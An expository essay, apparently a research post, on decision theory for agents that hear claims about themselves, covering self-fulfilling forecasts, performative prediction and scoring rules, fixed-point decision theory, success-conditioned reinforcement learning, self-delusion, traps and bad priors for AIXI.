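For a single probability q, a continuous reaction function r must have a fixed point, where r(q) = q. The difference r(q) − q can't be negative at q = 0 or positive at q = 1, and since r is continuous, the difference must equal zero somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to many numbers at once. Continuity is sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary. The contrarian has no fixed point because its reaction function jumps from above the line r = q to below it, but a function that jumps elsewhere might still have one.

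Harel collects objections to the assumption of continuity. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so it can't respond smoothly to a forecast. Newspapers also round their figures, and readers treat 42.9% and 43% as the same. The first objection is weaker if the forecast is about a probability, since each voter's probability of voting for a candidate can still vary smoothly. Rounding may rule out an exactly true announcement, but the nearest round number will be almost true unless people react very sharply to small differences.

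An agent that deliberately tries to prove forecasts wrong is a more serious problem. Harel describes a game in which a forecaster must announce a number and such an agent then picks the outcome, so the forecaster always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani knew of this case but thought it had little practical importance. Harel suggests it might arise when wheat growers face a price cap. They could produce less than the government's economist predicts, to discredit the economist and get the cap raised. This is plausible, though Harel admits that such motives would be hard to verify because the growers would hide them.

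The adviser also can't use the theorem to find the fixed point. For that he has to know the reaction function, and people sometimes react in ways nobody has thought of. In another of Harel's examples, a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and the announcement leads an engineer to invent one that can.

### "You are wrong about this"

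The same mathematics applies to claims about an agent's reliability. Suppose somebody has wired the button to a device that reads the agent's beliefs. If the agent's probability q that the button is safe is at least 1/2, the device turns the button into a trap, and otherwise it makes the button safe. An engineer truthfully tells the agent, "The button is safe if and only if you do not believe that it is." The truth value of "the button is safe" is then 1 if q is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This is the contrarian's reaction function, so no probability is a fixed point.

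In philosophy, an anti-expert is someone whose opinions on a subject tend to be the opposite of the truth. Andy Egan and Adam Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, argue that it is never rational to be confident that one is an anti-expert. A simple version of their argument assumes that the agent's probabilities are coherent (they obey the laws of probability) and that the agent knows what they are. In this version, A is the engineer's statement.

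1. If q is below 1/2, the agent knows that it does not believe the button is safe. So A is true exactly if the button is safe, and the agent must give A the probability q, which is below 1/2.
2. If q is 1/2 or more, the agent knows that it does believe this. So A is true exactly if the button is a trap, and the agent must give A the probability 1 − q, which is at most 1/2.
3. Either way, the agent's probability for A is at most 1/2.

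Onlookers can be certain of A while the agent cannot. MacKay said something similar about acts. Egan and Elga contrast this with learning that one is merely unreliable. A gambler who learns that her hunches about horses are no better than chance can accept this and become less confident. If she learns that they are worse than chance, she can bet against them, but then her considered opinion is the reverse of her hunch and is no longer anti-expert. Egan and Elga advise people with evidence of their own anti-expertise to give up the opinions in question.

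This is good advice for the gambler, but it doesn't help with the button. The agent may have watched the engineer install the device, and so have excellent evidence for A whatever it believes about the button. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie uses cases like this to question whether rational probabilities have to be coherent. Suppose we measure inaccuracy as the squared distance from the truth, summed over "safe" and "trap". The best coherent option is to give each a probability of 1/2. The button is then a trap, and the total inaccuracy is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that gives "safe" 1/2 and "trap" 1 has an inaccuracy of only 0.25, even though its probabilities add up to 1.5.

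Caie's arithmetic is correct, but the incoherent agent would pay 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if the button is safe and 1 for a bet that returns 1 if it is a trap, so it would lose 0.50 whatever happened. It seems less damaging to give up the assumption that the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. Suppose the agent gives "safe" a probability of 1/2 and also thinks it equally likely that its own probability is just below 1/2 or not below it. It can then be certain of A and still be coherent, because it thinks that either its probability is below 1/2 and the button is safe, or its probability is not below 1/2 and the button is a trap.

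### An adviser who can choose

When a reaction function has several fixed points, an honest adviser can choose among several forecasts, each of which will come true if he states it. The conformist presses the button if he tells it "you will certainly press the button" and doesn't if he tells it "you will certainly not press the button". He is right either way, even if pressing the button makes the agent lose 100. So a perfect forecasting record doesn't show that he knows anything about the button or wishes the agent well.

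One might hope that paying the adviser for accuracy would keep him neutral. Forecasters are often paid by a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports what he really believes. An example is the squared error, a penalty with the expected value

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q²

where q is the forecast and r is the true probability. If the forecast can't affect r, the penalty is smallest at q = r. But Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that this no longer holds for performative predictions, which influence the outcome they describe. Proper scoring rules give better expected scores when outcomes are closer to certain, so they reward a forecaster for making outcomes more extreme. With the conformist, a forecast of 1/2 has an expected penalty of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have none. The forecaster therefore avoids 1/2 and has no reason to care which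 of the other two he picks.

A forecaster may get a lower expected penalty by announcing something false. Suppose an agent is mildly conformist, with r(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. The only true announcement is 0.6, which gives the forecaster an expected penalty of 0.24. If he instead announces that the agent is certain to press, the true probability rises to 0.8 and his expected penalty falls to 0.20. Hudson reports a general result by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) that the forecasts with the best expected scores are typically not fixed points.

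Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast of this risk is true, since forecasting 90% lowers it to 20% and forecasting 20% raises it to 90%. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, which is fairly accurate but leads to the most deaths, because it is just low enough for the patient to miss the extra care.

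The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and then choose. The forecaster no longer influences the risk under either treatment, but he may still lie about one to steer the doctors towards the other if its results are easier to predict. Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and paying each one for being more accurate than the rest. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the doctors towards a predictable treatment, because this makes his rivals' task easier too. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by being the only one to depart from them. Hudson also proves that, with a suitable decision rule, every equilibrium leads to the treatment the doctors prefer. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. The scheme also avoids act claims, since the forecasters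 say what would follow from each treatment and leave the choice to the doctors.

### Letting the agent choose

The agent could also choose between the fixed points itself. Abram Demski, one of the two authors of *Embedded Agency*, described a theory of this kind in 2023, called fixed-point decision theory, which develops ideas by Scott Garrabrant and others. The agent does not start with a prior in the usual sense. It starts with a function b that takes any probability distribution p it might adopt, and gives the distribution that it thinks would hold if it adopted p. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b gives the same answer whatever the agent believes. The theory has two constraints:

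- **Epistemic:** the agent must settle on a distribution with b(p) = p.
- **Instrumental:** among these, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the agent's motor responds to its beliefs as the conformist does, so that the agent can settle on 0, 1/2 or 1 as its probability of pressing the button. With the original prior, pressing is worth −12, so these beliefs are worth 0, −6 and −12, and the agent settles on 0. If it knew that the button was safe, the same beliefs would be worth 0, 5 and 10, and it would settle on 1. In both cases, the motor then does what the agent believes it will do. The agent needs no separate list of possible actions, because an action is a part of the world that responds to its beliefs.

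Demski requires b to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. For the button that is safe only if the agent doubts it, b is discontinuous, but a continuous function that falls very steeply near 1/2 approximates it and has a fixed point there. Demski suggests thinking of continuity as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself, which resembles resolving Egan and Elga's problem by letting agents be uncertain about their own probabilities.

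*Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, an informal essay, objects to the idea that beliefs about one's own acts are special. In its example, a person believes she will go to the beach this evening because she has decided to go, and the belief may turn out false if she catches a cold or changes her mind. The objection is surely right about most human decisions. It doesn't cover cases like Bob's leap, where the belief affects the outcome directly, and the essay makes no claim about those.

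### Learning which beliefs come true

Demski's doubts about the theory concern learning. A robot should be able to find out which parts of the world respond to its beliefs, but it never observes the true reaction function, only what happens after it has settled on a belief. Demski imagines it weighting several hypotheses about the function and settling on a fixed point of their weighted average. After each outcome, it shifts weight to the hypotheses that were pulling its probability in the right direction.

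This can go wrong even if one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose the button is safe and the conformist's function, 3q² − 2q³, is correct, so the agent could press the button just by believing that it will. Under a second, false hypothesis, the probability of pressing is always half what the agent believes, or q/2. If the agent gives the two hypotheses equal weight, the only fixed point of the average is 0. The agent has to believe that it won't press, so it doesn't. Both hypotheses predict this, so the weights never change and the agent never discovers it could have pressed the button.

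An agent has a better chance of learning if its belief ends up near, but not exactly at, a stable fixed point. If the belief is 0.9, for example, the true probability is 0.972, so on average the outcomes favour hypotheses that pull the belief up towards 1. Near an unstable fixed point, the opposite happens. If the belief is 0.55, the true probability is about 0.575, so on average the outcomes count against any hypothesis that pulls the belief back to 1/2, even though 1/2 is a fixed point. Demski concludes that an agent can perhaps learn the stable fixed points but not the unstable ones, and presents this as a sketch rather than a proof.

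The restriction matters because the stable fixed points may be the bad ones. In Demski's example, a news network forecasts bank runs, and each week about 5% more banks have runs than it forecast. Honest reporters keep raising their figures to match, and the runs keep increasing. The network could cut its forecasts by 10%, but then it would no longer be reporting its honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed would add the 10% back.

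Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, is more optimistic and sees little wrong with keeping to the stable fixed points. Kosoy's main criticism is that Demski gives no version of the theory for an agent that acts repeatedly, which any proof about learning would need. Kosoy sketches one in which an agent watches two switches. It controls one of them through its beliefs, while the other moves at random like a fair coin, and it doesn't know which is which. The switch it controls exaggerates any leaning in its beliefs:

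f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2x − 1)

For instance, if the agent believes with probability 0.6 that this switch will go up, the true probability is about 0.79. An agent that starts with equal weights on the two hypotheses can settle on a belief of about 0.68 that the left-hand switch will go up. The hypothesis that it controls this switch then predicts "up" about 85% of the time, while the other predicts 50%. With a long enough record, the agent can tell the two apart, and as the weight shifts to the true hypothesis, it gains nearly full control of its switch. If the formula has a cube in place of the cube root, the true probability is closer to 1/2 than the agent's belief is. The only fixed point at the start is then 1/2, so the agent has no choice of which belief to settle on.

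Kosoy's sketch is encouraging for an agent learning to use its own motors, since a designer can wire them so that the useful beliefs are stable. It helps less with bank runs, because depositors' reactions determine which forecasts are stable, and the network can't choose how its viewers react.

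## When does such a claim change the strategy but not the beliefs?

Even if a claim stays true once the agent hears it, the adviser still has to consider what the agent will conclude from it. The agent might take "your regret will be at most 1" as evidence about the button, its own choice, or both. If its prior covers its own policies as well as environments, ordinary conditioning determines how much it updates its beliefs about each.

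### Dividing the news

Suppose the agent starts out treating its policy and its environment as independent. It gives each environment μ a probability w(μ) and each policy π a probability v(π), and its joint prior is the product:

P(μ, π) = w(μ) × v(π)

The function w is the prior over environments that any standard Bayesian agent has. The function v is the agent's self-model, its forecast of its own actions. Anyone who agrees with Spohn and Levi will reject v for a choice the agent is still making, though Levi accepts such forecasts for later choices.

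For each environment μ, write v(E, μ) for the total prior probability of the policies that make the claim E true in μ. To condition on E, the agent deletes every combination of environment and policy in which E is false, and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. This gives

P(μ | E) = w(μ) × v(E, μ) / P(E)

P(E) is the w-weighted average of v(E, μ) over all environments. So the agent's probability for an environment rises if the agent was more likely than average to make the claim true there, and falls if it was less likely. Its beliefs about the environment don't change if v(E, μ) is the same for every environment it considers possible.

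A claim about the policy alone always meets this condition. The same policies make "you will press the button" true in A and in B, so the agent becomes certain that it will press and still gives A a probability of 0.8. The condition also holds whenever the agent already knows its environment, because it then has no uncertainty about the environment. If an agent completely understands a puzzle that involves no chance and is told "you will fail", it can only conclude that it will approach the puzzle badly.

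Pressing is still worth −12 when the agent is certain that it will press, so the certainty gives it no reason to press. The claim changes what the agent does only if its designer made it act on its forecast of itself, or if the forecast is about a later act that affects what is worth doing now.

The product form also assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the policy itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where it does. If everyone knows that a make of self-driving car is timid, other drivers cut in front of it more often. An experiment that switched the car between careful and aggressive driving at random each day would miss this effect, because other drivers wouldn't know which style it was using. A car that learns "you will always drive carefully" should therefore expect to be cut off more often. It can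 keep the product form by treating how drivers respond to policies as part of the environment. The claim then changes the car's forecast of what drivers will do, but not its beliefs about how they respond.

An agent that ignores such a link can earn less. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues analyse, an agent that always takes only the closed box earns 10, and one that always takes both earns 5. But whatever policy the predictor has foreseen, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the closed one. Bell and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps trying both options and learns the value of each from experience can't settle on taking only the closed box.

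### The button again

Suppose the agent with the button thinks beforehand that it is equally likely to press the button or leave it alone. Its joint prior is then as follows.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Press | probability 0.4, regret 0 | probability 0.1, regret 100 |
| Leave alone | probability 0.4, regret 10 | probability 0.1, regret 0 |

When the agent conditions on "your regret will be at most 1", it rules out everything except pressing the button in A and not pressing it in B. The probabilities of these two cases rise from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent still gives A a probability of 0.8, because it had a 50% chance of making the claim true in each environment. But it is now certain that it is in A if it presses and in B if it doesn't.

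An evidential agent, which rates an act by what it is evidence for, now values pressing at 10 and leaving the button alone at 0, so it presses. A causal agent uses the unconditional probability of 0.8, values pressing at −12 as before, and leaves the button alone. The claim has reversed the evidential agent's choice without changing its probability for A.

This depends on the even split in v. If the agent had given pressing a probability of only 0.01, the surviving combinations would have prior probabilities of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198, and its probability for A would fall to about 0.04. A cautious agent that hears it will do well infers that caution was the right policy. A bold agent infers the reverse. If v(press) is above 5/7, the probability of A rises above 10/11, and even a causal agent presses. It is odd that the causal agent's choice should depend on a forecast of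 itself that it may have had little basis for. (It could go on revising the forecast until it agreed with the choice, which is a different procedure from conditioning.)

The evidential agent presses in all of these cases, as long as v(press) isn't zero. Once it conditions on an act, the prior probability of that act cancels out. This leaves a separate distribution over environments for each policy, as in Dennis's agent-referential reading.

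Which agent chooses well depends on why the adviser made the remark. Suppose he has examined the button, can foresee how the agent will react, and speaks only if the remark will turn out to be true. An agent that presses when it hears the remark will hear it only in A, where pressing earns 10. In B he keeps quiet and the agent leaves the button alone. This policy earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. An agent that leaves the button alone when it hears the remark will hear it only in B, and earns nothing in either environment. With this adviser, the evidential agent is right to press.

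Now suppose a designer wrote the remark into the agent's memory to make the agent bolder, without looking at the button. The agent then has the remark in B as well, and pressing is worth −12. If t is the probability that the remark came from the careful adviser, a policy of pressing is worth 8t − 12(1 − t), so the agent should press only if t is above 0.6. An agent that conditions only on the claim never considers this probability. It ought to condition on having received the claim from this source, which is equivalent only if the source makes the claim exactly when it is true.

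### "You will succeed"

If the agent knows its environment, a performance claim can only be news about its policy and its luck. Suppose a safe option pays 6, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 3 on average. When the agent conditions on a claim E, it multiplies the prior probability of each policy by the chance that the policy would make the claim true:

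P(π | E) = v(π) × P(E | π) / P(E)

Only the gamble can make "you will receive 10" true, so the agent becomes certain that it will gamble. If it acts on this forecast, it takes the worse option even though its beliefs about the odds haven't changed, and the claim turns out false seven times in ten. With even priors, "you will receive at least 6" instead favours the safe option, giving it a probability of 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 77%.

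Engineers use the same calculation to train policies. They record many attempts at a task, keep the successful ones, and train the policy to imitate what it did in them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that doing this exactly never lowers the success rate. For a single choice, the proportional improvement is

(standard deviation of the options' success rates ÷ their average)²

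If success means receiving at least 6, the success rates of the two options are 1 and 0.3. Their average is 0.65 and their standard deviation is 0.35, so the formula gives a 29% improvement, from 0.65 to about 0.84. The improvement can also be tiny, as in an example of Russo's where one option succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. An agent that starts by choosing evenly raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, although it could reach 0.505 by always taking the better option.

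The guarantee covers only success as the engineer defines it. In the gambling example, if success means receiving 10, conditioning raises the success rate from 0.15 to 0.3 but lowers the average payoff from 4.5 to 3.

### Policies that count on luck

One possible way to avoid this is to make success a matter of degree, so that a payoff of 6 counts as a partial success. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a family of methods that do this. At each step, the model contains a variable that is true with a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. The agent assumes that all of these variables are true and infers its actions from that assumption. For a single choice, this means weighting each outcome by exp(payoff/α), where α is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the agent prefers higher payoffs.

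With α = 2, the safe option gets a weight of exp(3), or about 20.1. The gamble gets

0.3 × exp(5) + 0.7 × exp(0) ≈ 45.2

With even priors, the agent therefore gambles with probability 45.2/65.3, or about 69%. The large weight on winning outweighs the more likely outcome of getting nothing. Levine calls the resulting policies optimistic and risk-seeking, and warns that they can be disastrous when the bad outcome is very bad.

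This goes wrong because the agent conditions both its policy and its luck on success. Given that it gambles and succeeds in this graded sense, it estimates its chance of winning at about 0.98, up from 0.3. It then chooses as if it would have that chance, although the real chance is still 0.3. If the result of every action were certain, there would be no luck to condition on, and the method would favour actions with higher payoffs.

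Levine's remedy keeps the chances at their true values and fits only the policy. Among distributions over acts and outcomes with those true chances, the agent picks the one closest to the distribution it got by conditioning. This choice maximizes the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, which is a bonus for randomness. In the example, the agent now weights each option by the exponential of its average payoff.

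| | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success, α = 2 | 31% | 69% |
| Chances held fixed, α = 2 | 82% | 18% |
| Conditioning on success, α = 1 | 6% | 94% |
| Chances held fixed, α = 1 | 95% | 5% |

Lowering the temperature makes the agent pursue payoffs more single-mindedly. This moves it towards the better option if the chances are held fixed, but towards the worse one under plain conditioning. Levine admits that holding the chances fixed is a little unsatisfying, since it departs from pure inference. The rule that an agent may infer its policy, but not its luck, from its success has to come from outside probability theory, and causal decision theory already contains such a rule.

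The same problem arose with policies trained to match a stated return, or total reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such policies in 2019, and the Decision Transformer made them popular in 2021. The model trains on recorded attempts, learning to predict the next action given the history so far and the return that the attempt went on to earn. The user then asks for a high return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) explains why this fails when chance matters, and *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) tries to condition only on the part of the future that the agent controls. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) gives a guarantee for environments that involve chance, provided that the method accurately estimates the right return to ask for and that small errors in this estimate change the policy only slightly. Russo shows how the failure develops as the user asks for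 higher returns. In one example, 99 options pay 0.5 on average but often pay close to 0 or 1, while one option reliably pays about 0.9. Imitating only the attempts that beat a fairly high threshold picks out the reliable option. Beyond a certain point, raising the threshold favours the volatile options instead, and the policy ends up worse than it began.

### Starting what one may not finish

An agent can also have a good reason to act on a claim about its policy alone, if the claim concerns what it will do later. Suppose a project pays 10 if the agent finishes it and −4 if the agent starts but gives up. Not starting pays 0. If p is the chance that the agent would finish once it had started, starting is worth

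10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

At p = 0.2 the expected value of starting is −1.2, so the agent doesn't start. Then a friend says, "You will finish." The agent conditions on this, p rises to 1, and the expected value of starting rises to 10. The agent now starts, although its beliefs about the project and its payoffs haven't changed. A much weaker claim would have been enough, since starting is worthwhile whenever p is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

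If he had said nothing, the agent wouldn't have started and so wouldn't have finished. His remark may therefore be true only because he made it. To make it honestly, he has to know that the agent would finish if it started. If its chance of finishing is really 0.2 and his encouragement doesn't raise it, he will be wrong four times in five, and the agent will lose 1.2 on average by trusting him.

"You will not finish" is much safer to say. An agent that believes this forecast values starting the project at −4 and doesn't start, so the forecast comes true even if the agent would have finished easily if it had started.

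Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person should take her own future behaviour as given in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the standard example to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith, though it is better known from a 1986 article by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no job. The professor could review the paper, but would freely choose not to after agreeing.

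Actualists think the professor should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action the professor could carry out. A standard Bayesian agent such as AIXI behaves like a possibilist, since it chooses a whole policy at once and "agree, then review" is the best one. This is harmless as long as the agent will carry out the policy. If something later changes its behaviour, the agent will keep agreeing to review papers that it never reads.

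Actualism seems to contradict itself, because it implies that the professor ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write the review. Jackson and Pargetter's reply, which appears in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that the professor can still do everything he ought. If he said yes and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it, so he would have had no duty to say no. In another passage, which appears in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare, which depends on the question being asked. This removes the contradiction. But while the student waits for an answer, the professor can only choose between yes and no, and the forecast of what he will do afterwards seems clearly relevant to that choice.

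### Forecasts as excuses

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen White imagines someone who wants to call his mother on Mother's Day but expects that he will say something cruel once they are talking. Calling and being kind would be best, sending an email second best, and calling and being cruel worst. White agrees with Spohn and Levi that the probability of an act is no reason for or against that same act, but points out that their argument doesn't apply here, because the caller is deciding whether to pick up the phone and his forecast is about what he will do later.

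Another philosopher, Berislav Marušić, objects that the caller is evading a decision. How he speaks to his mother is up to him, so he should decide to be kind rather than predict that he won't be. White replies that the caller can accept full responsibility for what he would say and still doubt that a resolution he makes now will last. This seems right, because in the project example the agent's present choice is whether to start, and deciding now to finish does not by itself raise p.

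A simple way to use such forecasts is to choose the option with the highest expected value, treating one's own later acts as uncertain. An option can then be the best choice even if the agent probably won't follow through. In an example of White's, a criminal outside a police station is fairly sure that if he goes in, he will lose his nerve and leave without confessing. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

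White thinks this approach permits too much. Pierre has promised to keep a friend's secret but is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he will give it away eventually, so he may as well do so tonight, when it will impress people. Unlike the caller, Pierre isn't trying to limit the harm his failing will do. White proposes that when people settle for second best because they expect to fail, they may not count any reason that is also a reason against the best course. Sparing the mother's feelings is a reason to email rather than call and be cruel, but it isn't a reason against calling and being kind, so it counts. Impressing people is a reason against keeping the secret, and loyalty outweighs it, so it doesn't count.

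The two approaches can give different answers about the project. Suppose a person's chance of finishing is 0.3, which makes starting worth 0.2, and if she doesn't start she can watch television for the evening, which is worth 1. By expected value, she should watch television. On White's proposal, she may not count the television, because it is also a reason against finishing the project, and finishing outweighs it. She may count only the risk of losing 4, which isn't enough to justify not starting, so she should start. By her own estimate, this leaves her 0.8 worse off on average than watching television. White accepts such losses on the grounds that people shouldn't treat their own failings as an opportunity.

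This is a plausible ideal for people, but it is hard to apply to a Bayesian agent. White notes that the rule would be trivial if all reasons came from a single value, and a Bayesian agent has already combined everything it cares about into one utility. White also observes that some acts make a person more likely to follow through, which is more useful to such an agent. A smoker who is trying to quit might keep her last pack because she will probably relapse and a new one costs $10, but throwing it away makes a relapse less likely. Similarly, if the agent can raise its chance of finishing the project from 0.2 to 0.5 by paying 1 for a supervisor, starting becomes worth 14 × 0.5 − 4 − 1 = 2.

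### Learning from one's own actions

An agent can also make the opposite mistake, and change its beliefs about the world because of something it has just done. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An agent has learned to predict an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The agent must now choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is.

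1. The agent predicts that the expert would open either box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1.
2. It treats this choice like any other evidence. In its model, whoever opens box 1 does so because the prize is there.
3. It concludes that the prize is certainly in box 1.
4. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one, and it finds a frog half the time.

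Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. It can't happen with the product prior w × v, because under that prior an act on its own is no evidence about the environment. The agent's model of the expert isn't a product, because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was.

Their remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, to intervene on something is to set it from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes. If θ is the hidden location of the prize, a is the agent's action and o is what it observes, the two ways of updating are

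conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action. The agent still learns from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

The mistake can persist even when the agent gets plenty of feedback. Ortega and colleagues also simulate an agent that imitates an expert on a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the agent plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Compared with any other machine, the odds that machine 3 is the best should be divided by 3. But if the agent also conditions on its own choice, it multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they double after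 a loss. In one of the simulated runs, the agent played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. In the three runs where the researchers treated its choices as interventions, the agent tried several machines and then came to favour machine 1.

To use this remedy, a designer has to know what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if someone placed the prize according to the agent's choice, choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there, and the agent would be right to be certain of it.

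In the button example, too, the agent's beliefs are no longer a product once it has conditioned on "your regret will be at most 1". It treats pressing as evidence of A, just as it treats opening box 1 as evidence of the prize. If the designer wrote the remark into its memory without looking at the button, this inference is self-delusion. If the remark came from the careful adviser, who would have kept quiet in B had he foreseen the agent pressing, then pressing really is evidence of A. In that case, an agent that always treats pressing as an intervention and keeps its probability of A at 0.8 misses a policy worth 8.

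An agent can delude itself in the same way by choosing its own target. Ortega and colleagues note that picking a goal is itself an action, so an agent that conditions on reaching the goal gets false information about what it can't observe. Suppose an agent has learned from records of people who knew whether the button was a trap, and its user asks for a payoff of 10. In the records, only people in A earned 10, so the agent concludes that it is in A and presses the button. But the user chose 10 without knowing anything about the button.

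## Can an agent be told that it will do well in an unknown environment?

A designer who can't describe the environment an agent will face would still like a guarantee that the agent will do well there. Such guarantees exist when the agent can recover from its mistakes, but not when the environment contains traps, from which it can't recover. The designer may then be tempted to assume the guarantee by building the agent to believe that it is in an environment where it can learn to do well.

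### What traps do to guarantees

Suppose the agent meets the button every day for 10,000 days, and in environment B it loses 100 with each press but suffers no lasting harm. The agent can press once and see what happens. It keeps pressing every day if it loses nothing, as in A, and never presses again if it loses 100, as in B. Its average regret is tiny in both environments, at most 0.01 a day.

Now suppose that one press in B loses the agent 100 on that day and on every later day. A and B look the same until the agent presses, so its chance of pressing on the first day is the same in both. In choosing that chance, it has to weigh the large losses from pressing in B against the reward it would miss by not pressing in A. The lowest average regret it can guarantee is about 9.1 a day, which it gets by pressing on the first day with probability 1/11 and otherwise never pressing.

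Learning theorists express this difference with a discount factor γ, a number below 1. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ times as much as a reward now, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. They rescale the total so that a constant reward has the same value for every γ. A class of environments is learnable if we can choose a policy for each γ so that, in every environment in the class, regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The reward lost to a few experiments becomes negligible in this limit, but the reward lost to a trap does not. The class of all computable environments is not learnable, and since AIXI's prior covers all of them, AIXI has no general guarantee of low regret.

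Vanessa Kosoy gives a starker example. A panel has two indistinguishable buttons, one leading to Heaven and one to Hell, and anyone who hasn't pressed either within a minute goes to Hell. If Heaven is worth 1 and Hell 0, an agent that presses the left-hand button with probability p has a regret of 1 − p if that button leads to Heaven and at least p if it leads to Hell, so its regret is 1/2 or more in at least one of the two environments. Yet each environment is learnable on its own, by an agent that always presses the button leading to Heaven there, so learnability is a property of a whole class of environments.

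The answer also depends on how the designer describes the agent's ignorance. If a fair coin inside the environment determines which button leads to Heaven, there is only one environment, no policy scores better than 1/2 in it, and every policy that presses a button in time has zero regret. Kosoy points out that the trap has disappeared although the agent's prospects are the same. A designer could likewise treat the 0.8 in the original button example as a chance within a single environment. Leaving the button alone would then have zero regret, so telling the agent that its regret will be small would be true but useless.

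### Unlucky priors

The designer could give up on guarantees and simply let the agent maximize expected utility under its prior. How well this works depends heavily on the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that some priors make AIXI behave very badly even though they give a positive probability to every computable environment. One of these, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow almost any rule that its author likes:

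1. Choose any computable policy, such as never lifting one's left arm, and a small number ε. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. Define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary prior predicts for as long as AIXI follows the policy. After the first departure, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Give this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), and give the ordinary prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, hell gets about 99%.
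4. While AIXI obeys, the two make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change their weights.
5. Departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore obeys for as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than ε.

Kosoy calls this kind of belief "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that thinks lifting its arm may well send it to hell never lifts it, and so never learns otherwise. Leike and Hutter also show that, for any computable policy, even a terrible one, some prior makes AIXI score within ε of that policy in every environment. They construct another prior under which all policies look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

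A bad prior does much less harm to a system that only makes predictions. Such a system sees the right answer whether or not it predicted it, and when it predicts a computable sequence, choosing a different universal prior adds only a limited number of errors. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration and optimism among the possible remedies. Optimism usually means assuming the best about whatever the agent hasn't tried, because it will soon find out if it is wrong. Either remedy can correct an agent's false belief that an action leads to hell, but neither helps if the action really does lead there.

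### A prior that assumes success

The designer wants an agent that is optimistic about traps without being reckless. One way is to give more prior weight to environments in which the agent will have low regret, but this is circular, because the prior determines the policy and the policy determines which environments have low regret. Dennis's strategy-referential reading of a claim is circular in the same way.

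Kosoy proposed a way to close the circle while discussing a research agenda from 2018 that applies the mathematical theory of learning to artificial intelligence. (*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is a later overview of its problems and results.) The optimistic prior ξ is a solution of

ξ(μ) = ξ₀(μ) × exp(−β × R(π, μ)) / Z

where

- μ is an environment, and ξ₀(μ) is the probability it had before the designer made any assumption about success;
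- π is the policy that the agent follows if its prior is ξ;
- R(π, μ) is the regret of that policy in μ;
- β says how strong the assumption is, with β = 0 giving back the original prior;
- Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The unknown ξ appears on both sides because π depends on it. Unlike an agent that conditions on "your regret will be at most 1", this agent needs no forecast of its own actions, because it computes its policy from the prior as usual.

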